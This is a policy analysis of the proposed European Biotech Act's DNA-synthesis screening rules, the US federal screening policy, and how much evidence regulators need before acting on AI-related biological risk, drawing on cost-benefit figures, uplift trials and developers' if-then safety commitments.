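### The EU puts screening into a biotech law

EU member states have different rules on screening synthetic DNA orders, or none. When the European Commission proposed the *European Biotech Act* on 16 December 2025, it argued that this raises companies' compliance costs, puts them on an unequal footing and weakens prevention. Most of the Act is meant to make European health biotechnology more competitive, for example through faster approval of clinical trials and easier access to finance.

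The screening rules would apply to a list of "biotechnology products of concern". *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, groups the duties under screening, record-keeping and reporting. Companies that make DNA or RNA to order would have to verify the identity and legitimacy of anyone buying a potentially dangerous sequence. Suppliers of benchtop machines would have to build in a mechanism to stop the machines from making such sequences. Firms outside the EU that sell to European customers would have the same duties. Suppliers would not need a licence, so public authorities would mainly monitor and inspect them.

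Several industry representatives told the Commission that they supported common rules. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who agree to screen orders, account for more than half of the world's synthesis capacity. They compete with firms that skip the checks and can deliver faster for less. This disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper if the cost of screening stays the same. For example, a hypothetical €2 check would be 2 per cent of the price of a €100 order but 10 per cent of the price of a €20 order. A law requiring every supplier to pay for screening would remove the competitive advantage of skipping it.

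### What the Commission's figures show

The European Commission set out its detailed evidence in *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff analysis dated 26 May, more than five months after the proposal. The analysis relies heavily on a RAND cost-benefit study that also came out in 2026. Unless the Commission saw early results, the study's figures did not lead it to propose the rules, but they could still influence whether Parliament and the Council accept the proposal.

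RAND's analysis, which supports the law, assumed that companies would screen 98 per cent of EU orders under it and that screening of orders elsewhere would rise by about 10 per cent. In its model, the risk of accidents falls by 86 per cent and the risk of misuse by 35 per cent, so almost two thirds of the misuse risk remains. Misuse probably falls less because a determined attacker might look for another way to get the DNA, while a careless laboratory won't.

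| Effect in the EU, per year | € million |
| --- | --- |
| Direct costs to suppliers | 10.5 to 22.2 |
| Direct costs to customers | 16.4 |
| Enforcement by the EU and member states | About 15 |
| Lost productivity at suppliers | 12.3 to 24.8 |
| Research delayed, dropped or made more expensive | 97 |
| **Total cost, using the highest estimates** | **176** |
| **Estimated benefit in 2027** | **2,900** |

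The law's estimated benefit is about 16 times its cost, so it would still pay for itself if the true benefit were only 7 per cent of the estimate. About €1.2 billion of the estimated benefit comes from preventing accidents, which is nearly seven times the highest cost estimate. On these figures, the law would be worth having even if it never stopped an attack and AI added nothing to the risk.

The estimates of the underlying risk are much shakier. The Commission's chapter on screening puts the chance of a pandemic-scale event involving synthetic DNA or RNA at 1 per cent a year, and the harm to the EU at €19.6 trillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of €196 billion a year, and cutting even that by 35 per cent would be worth about €69 billion, not €2.9 billion. Working backwards from the claimed benefits gives a very different starting point:

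(€1.8 billion ÷ 0.35) + (€1.2 billion ÷ 0.86) ≈ €6.5 billion a year

That is a thirtieth of €196 billion, and the chapter does not explain the gap. RAND may have assumed that the orders covered by the law account for only a small part of the danger. The 1 per cent also looks high beside Righetti's central estimate of 0.15 per cent a year for lone attackers today, even though that estimate counted far smaller epidemics. However, the Commission's figure also covers accidents and other kinds of attacker. The benefits exceed the costs whichever starting point is right, but a legislator should ask the Commission how these numbers fit together before quoting one.

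Some of the Commission's other evidence is simpler and, I would argue, more persuasive than the model.

In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed test orders for synthetic DNA from a virus that caused a historical pandemic, and suppliers filled almost all of them. This tested the safeguard directly, so the result doesn't depend on assumptions about who might attack or how often. The Commission also mentions several people in the EU who tried to carry out biological attacks in recent years. Those cases show that some people intend such attacks, but the reports the Commission cites concern toxins, which an attacker can obtain without ordering any DNA.

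### How much of the EU's case depends on AI

The Commission's chapter on screening cites no benchmark score or uplift trial. The Commission attributes the danger to falling DNA prices and to the fact that anyone can look up the genomes of many viruses. It presents AI mainly as a way to make screening cheaper. Acelas and colleagues (2026), whom the Commission cites, estimate that automation could cut the cost of verifying a customer from €1 to €0.20. The Commission does not mention until the next chapter, on biodefence, that advances in AI and biological engineering make it easier to design or modify pathogens.

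Because the case leaves out AI, a new trial that finds no uplift can't overturn it, and new models won't make it outdated. But it also omits a reason to act soon. If AI is quickly increasing the number of people who could use synthetic DNA to do harm, a law that takes effect in 2027 is more useful than the same law in 2030. The Commission's chapter does not estimate how much harm that delay could cause.

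### Where Parliament and the Council stand

The European Parliament recognised the need for biosecurity screening standards in a July 2025 resolution, before the Commission proposed the Act. Parliament's public health and industry committees now lead on the Act. EU Reporter says the environment committee delivered the first opinion, and treats that opinion as an early sign of a dispute over extra intellectual property protection for a small number of health products.

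At a Council meeting on 16 June 2026, EU health ministers agreed a position on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. They held only a first debate on the regulation that contains the screening rules, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. In its background note for that debate, *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026), the Council of the EU asked how to boost health biotechnology in the EU.

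Screening is therefore a small part of a large package, and the strongest disputes are about other parts. The screening rules may pass with little opposition as a result, or they may be delayed for years until there is agreement on drug patents. In *European biotech act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, Amand-Eeckhout (2026) expected the Commission to propose a second act, on industrial biotechnology, later in 2026. If the first act stalls, Parliament and the Council could ask the Commission to put the screening rules in a separate, shorter law.

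### The American policy

The United States has moved faster, but its rules cover fewer buyers. A policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. Those suppliers must verify their customers and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, though a future administration could revise it. It does not cover privately funded buyers, whereas the EU proposal would apply whoever paid for the research. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王方, welcomes the move from voluntary checks to verified ones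 but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

### Cost and small suppliers

The Commission estimates direct costs to suppliers at 2 to 4 per cent of a European market worth roughly €500 million a year. The lower estimate, €10.5 million, covers the 70 or so companies that do not yet screen their customers, or about €150,000 each, mostly for an extra member of staff. A firm with 50 employees could absorb that cost, but one with five might not be able to.

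The European Commission replies that screening is practical for small firms. Firms with 40 to 50 staff told its researchers that screening takes between half and one full-time post, and one small company that screens every order said this did not slow it down. Companies that chose to screen are probably those that found it easiest, so their experience may not be typical. A better reply is that free screening software already exists, and that a very small supplier could share a compliance officer with others or pay a specialist firm per order. Small suppliers that already screen would gain from the law, because competitors could no longer undercut them by skipping the checks.

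Customers may lose more than suppliers. The largest cost in the Commission's table is €97 million a year in lost research. The Commission bases this figure on what it calls a very conservative assumption, that about 10 per cent of researchers would switch to making DNA in their own laboratories at a much higher cost per order. If that many did switch, a good deal of DNA production would also move from companies that screen orders to machines in laboratories.

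### Machines already in laboratories

A benchtop machine lets users make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from a supplier, so the check has to happen inside the machine. The EU proposal and the American policy both require this for new machines. Under the American policy, with limited exceptions, a machine must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised. The Commission counts only four manufacturers of these machines in the EU, so regulators could work with each of them directly.

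Gronvall worries about the large number of machines already in use. The American policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require it. DSIT's guidance partly addresses the problem by recommending that, where a machine runs only on its manufacturer's own chemicals, the manufacturer check whoever buys those chemicals, even if it sold the machine before the guidance existed. The UK could make that recommendation a legal duty at little cost. The duty would not cover every old machine, and for the rest a buy-back scheme is probably the most practical option, though someone would have to pay for it.

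### Suppliers abroad

About four fifths of the world's DNA synthesis companies are outside the EU, and DNA is easy to post. The EU proposal covers foreign firms that sell to European customers, but inspectors can't easily visit laboratories on other continents, and customs officers can't tell from a tube what sequence is inside. The Star reports that the UK plan, too, will have limited effect without coordination with other major centres of gene synthesis.

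The usual reply is that a supplier that wants European or American customers has to build a screening system for them, and can then screen its other customers at little extra cost. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American market-access requirements could spread screening around the world in this way, through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. NTI is less hopeful about firms that serve only private customers, since the American policy gives them no reason to bear the cost.

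The EU's proposal would put more pressure on foreign suppliers than the American policy does, because it would cover every buyer in the EU market. The UK's market is much smaller, so a British law would have most effect abroad if its requirements matched the EU's and a supplier could meet both with one system. In its July report, the UK government recorded a technical exchange with the EU that included synthesis screening.

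## How much evidence should a regulator wait for?

How much evidence a regulator should wait for depends mostly on what it wants to do. A filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot is cheap and easy to remove, so even a small chance that the model could help an attacker may justify one. A ban on publishing certain models or tools could hold back medical research for years, so it needs much stronger evidence. In much of the public argument about "evidence-based" AI policy, people treat the evidence needed for a filter and for a ban as one question.

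AI models improve faster than anyone can study their effects, which creates the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe. Rules made too early are hard to repeal once companies and officials have organised their work around them. A regulator who waits may find that thousands of people have already downloaded a dangerous open-weight model.

### The case for waiting

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public evidence on chatbots and biological AI tools and found it too weak to support the popular concern. They discussed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack. The 2023 classroom exercise had no comparison group, and the RAND and OpenAI trials were inconclusive. In the fourth study, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not make clear whether chance could explain it. Three of the four studies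 involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so a flaw in its methods could have affected all three.

Peppin and colleagues' main objection was that they knew of no experiment linking better information to success at the later stages of an attack. If a law required every developer to test its models' knowledge of biology, the tests might therefore measure the wrong thing, and a low score might reassure people who should still be worried. They wanted policymakers to concentrate on models built or trained for biology, and to fund better experiments before making weak ones compulsory.

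Part of this critique is out of date because later trials found large gains for novices on written tasks. The objection about the later stages has held up better, since the largest laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main measure. Peppin and colleagues also warned against reading their paper as a dismissal of the risk, which they said "would be irresponsible".

### The case against waiting for proof

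Some people want regulators to wait for more evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand the marginal risk from AI. The best reason for this view is that the costs of a new rule are fairly certain, while its benefits depend on a danger that nobody has measured.

For biological weapons, though, the only conclusive proof might be an attack, because nobody can ethically test whether AI helps someone cause an epidemic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares this with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. At 95 per cent confidence, nine successes rule out only a failure rate above 28 per cent, so the record was far less reassuring than it felt.

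Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". This history does not show that people who ask for evidence about AI are insincere, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating them all alike.

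Casper and colleagues' solution is to separate substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, limit what a company may do. Process rules govern how it works and often require it to record or disclose something, as nutrition labelling rules do. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, and the UK had adopted one, by setting up AISI.

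Companies object that such rules are a burden and could lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers had already promised to do the most demanding items on the list, and that stricter rules would follow only if legislators found the new information persuasive. A bigger problem is that registering a model does not stop anyone from misusing it. If a dangerous capability arrived quickly, a government with only process rules would know more about the danger but have no safeguard in place.

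Casper also co-authored Peppin and colleagues' review. The two papers are compatible, because one can believe both that the early studies were poor and that governments should require companies to help produce better ones.

### Agreeing the response in advance

An if-then commitment specifies a test result and what must happen if a model reaches it. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example involving chemical and biological weapons. The commitment takes effect if a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of carrying out a catastrophic attack. Karnofsky imagines this person having a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

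Under the "then", the developer may release the model only in a form from which even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both has to wait.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree to this approach. Those who expect the capability soon get a promise of safeguards, while those who think it will never arrive expect companies to pay for little more than testing. In 2024, Transformer noted that a group of prominent researchers calling for evidence-based policy had proposed something very similar, a blueprint matching possible future conditions to policy responses.

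It is hard to know when a model has met the condition, because nobody can run the experiment that would measure Karnofsky's 10 per cent directly. Besides benchmarks and harmless laboratory tasks, Karnofsky describes experiments in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices by text message. These could show which steps advice helps with most, and whether expert advice is enough to make the difference. All these tests are easier than the real task or only resemble it, so Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by adding safeguards when a model gets close to the threshold. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues still listed the lack of standard capability thresholds as a gap. Companies set their own thresholds, including for the tiers in the EU's Code of Practice.

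### What Anthropic and OpenAI did without proof

Anthropic applied an if-then commitment when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on related tests and Anthropic could no longer rule it out.

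Anthropic therefore added classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan requests and answers and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of Opus 4. It said it might remove the new safeguards if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Seven experts each spent three to five hours testing a version without the usual refusals. They rated its success on the tasks they attempted at about 7.7 out of 10, but also found mistakes that could set a partly trained person back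 by months. The system scored below the median PhD scientist on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

OpenAI acted because its previous models had been close to the threshold and small improvements add up. Suppose a company sets its threshold at helping an extra 10 per cent of novices complete a task, and each of five new models helps 2 per cent more than the last. No single release looks alarming, but the fifth model reaches the threshold. A regulator that compared each model only with the one before would miss this. OpenAI gave the same explanation for adding safeguards to GPT-5, saying that it had no definitive evidence and was taking a precaution. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member as saying that releasing ChatGPT Agent without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

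Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put the safeguards in place at "reasonable costs" to its operations. That assessment leaves out the effects on other people, such as a vaccine researcher whose legitimate question the classifier blocks, though Anthropic lets some vetted organisations bypass certain blocks.

More demanding commitments did not last. Anthropic had described its policy as a promise not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. In February 2026 it removed that language, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful competitors would take the lead. It kept its existing biological safeguards but turned protection against theft by the most capable states into a recommendation for the whole industry. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* had already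 noted that a 2023 promise to define the next level of safeguards in advance had disappeared from the policy.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they think being honest is better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause.

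A voluntary if-then commitment therefore seems to work when the "then" is a small burden, but is much less dependable when following through would make a company lose its place in the market. A law could bind every developer in that market to the same condition, which would weaken the argument about competitors. But it would be slower to change if the condition turned out to be badly chosen. Legislators could reduce that problem by defining the dangerous capability in the law and letting the regulator update the tests for it.

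### Showing danger and failing to show safety

Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold and for any model that the company had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. This put the burden of proof on those claiming a model was safe, whereas most calls for evidence before regulation put it on those claiming a model is dangerous.

The difference matters most when the evidence is poor. The 153-person laboratory trial estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by between 0.74 and 2.62. Suppose a regulator would accept a multiplier of up to 1.5. The table compares the trial's result with two invented ones.

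| Range of plausible effects | If someone must show danger | If the company must show safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 to 1.2 (invented) | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| 0.74 to 2.62 (the 2025 trial) | No extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |
| 1.8 to 3.0 (invented) | Extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |

The actual trial does not show whether the effect is above or below 1.5, so the outcome depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof.

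The burden of proof also affects who wants better evidence. A company that can sell its model until someone else proves it dangerous gains nothing from paying for a large trial. If the company has to show that the model is safe enough, a large trial could save it the cost of unnecessary safeguards. The EU AI Act puts this burden on companies once a model passes the Act's compute threshold.

No company can prove that a model is completely safe, because someone may later find a better way to use it. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on companies therefore has to say how much evidence is enough, and should consider who can afford to produce it. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is a small sum for OpenAI but could be more than a university group that publishes a protein model can afford.

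### How far outsiders can trust the evidence

Companies control access to their models and decide which results to publish. Bengio and colleagues say developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Reed and colleagues found that a few recommended details were missing from all three of the company reports they checked. A company could also mislead people without reporting anything false. Suppose it ran four trials that, like the 2025 trial, each had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The chance that at least one trial missed the effect would be 98 per cent, and the company could publish only that one.

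A company may even avoid looking for a problem. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns firms against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

Developers can fairly reply that they have published results against their own interests, including Anthropic's reports that its models help people write better plans. They are also the only ones who can test a model early in its development. The best remedy is to make selective publication easier to detect. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a template for reporting tests in which developers state whether they ran any evaluations that they did not report. It also mentions a way to register a confidential plan before a test. The developer publishes a hash, a short code computed from the plan, and later shows the plan to a regulator. If even one word had changed, the code would no longer match. This would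 not reveal a test that the developer never registered, so a regulator would also need the power to demand a full list of tests.

Secrecy also makes it harder for others to repeat an experiment, which normally gives scientists more confidence in the result. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that many studies of AI and biological risk had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated. Anthropic did not disclose which biological threats it had focused on in designing its safeguards, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. That is a good reason, but outsiders cannot judge whether the company chose the right threats.

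A confidential test can still be replicated. AISI and a laboratory appointed by the EU's AI Office could each run it, then publish the number of participants and whether their results agreed. This would be less convincing than open science, because both teams might share a mistaken assumption that an outside critic would have noticed, but much better than an unreplicated result.

Funding is harder to assess. No public figure seems to exist for the share of this research that a handful of philanthropic funders support, but the field is small and the same organisations recur. An industry body and two philanthropic ones paid for the 153-person trial. Peppin and colleagues' sceptical review had co-authors at Cohere and Mistral AI, two companies that build general-purpose models. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI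 policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

A developer may prefer research that finds little danger, while a foundation that gives money because it fears a catastrophe may prefer research that finds a lot. These biases may not cancel out. But a funder's preferences do not make a result wrong, and good methods limit their effect. The design of the 2025 trial, for example, left little room to bias the result. Funders have more influence over which questions researchers ask. Unconditional public money would help reduce that influence, though even the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab will depend partly on two developers.

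### When a weak case is enough

A regulator can compare measures by asking what each would gain if the danger were real and what it would waste if it were not. If G is the net gain in the first case and L is the loss in the second, the measure is worth adopting when the probability of danger is higher than

L ÷ (L + G)

The figures below are invented and cover five years. The cheap measure costs £20 million a year and the costly one £400 million. If the danger is real, the cheap measure prevents an average of £200 million of harm a year and the costly one £1.2 billion. The regulator learns after one year whether the danger is real and, if it isn't, ends the measure where possible.

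| Measure | Net gain if the danger is real | Loss if it is not | Average result at 5% probability | Average result at 20% probability | Worth adopting above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap, can end after a year | £900 million | £20 million | +£26 million | +£164 million | 2% |
| Costly, can end after a year | £4 billion | £400 million | −£180 million | +£480 million | 9% |
| Costly, takes five years to end | £4 billion | £2 billion | −£1.7 billion | −£800 million | 33% |

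Being able to end the costly measure after a year by itself lowers the probability of danger needed to justify it from 33 per cent to 9 per cent. A regulator who put the probability at 5 per cent should therefore adopt only the cheap measure. At 20 per cent, the costly measure would be worth adopting only if the regulator could end it after a year.

Filters on hosted chatbots are close to the first row, so Anthropic and OpenAI could reasonably add them without proof. Many process rules belong there too. A broad restriction on biological AI tools looks more like the third row, because research that scientists abandon or move abroad may not come back when the restriction ends. A regulator needs evidence about the particular tools to justify that kind of measure.

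Reversibility helps only if the regulator learns something during the first year. If nobody runs the necessary study, the regulator will have no new evidence for deciding whether to end the measure, and a temporary rule may become permanent by default. A costly precaution should therefore come with an expiry date and money for research. Even a trial several times the size of the 2025 one would probably cost only a few per cent of the £400 million in the example. Cheap measures need expiry dates too, because 50 of them at £20 million each would cost £1 billion a year.

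Doing nothing can also be irreversible, because a developer can still release an open-weight model after a three-month delay but cannot undo a release. A fairly small chance of serious danger could justify that delay while someone runs more tests. It would not justify a permanent ban on open-weight models, which would deprive researchers of tools they can inspect and adapt. Karnofsky similarly thinks some risks may be large enough to justify better security for closed models but too small to justify giving up the benefits of open ones.
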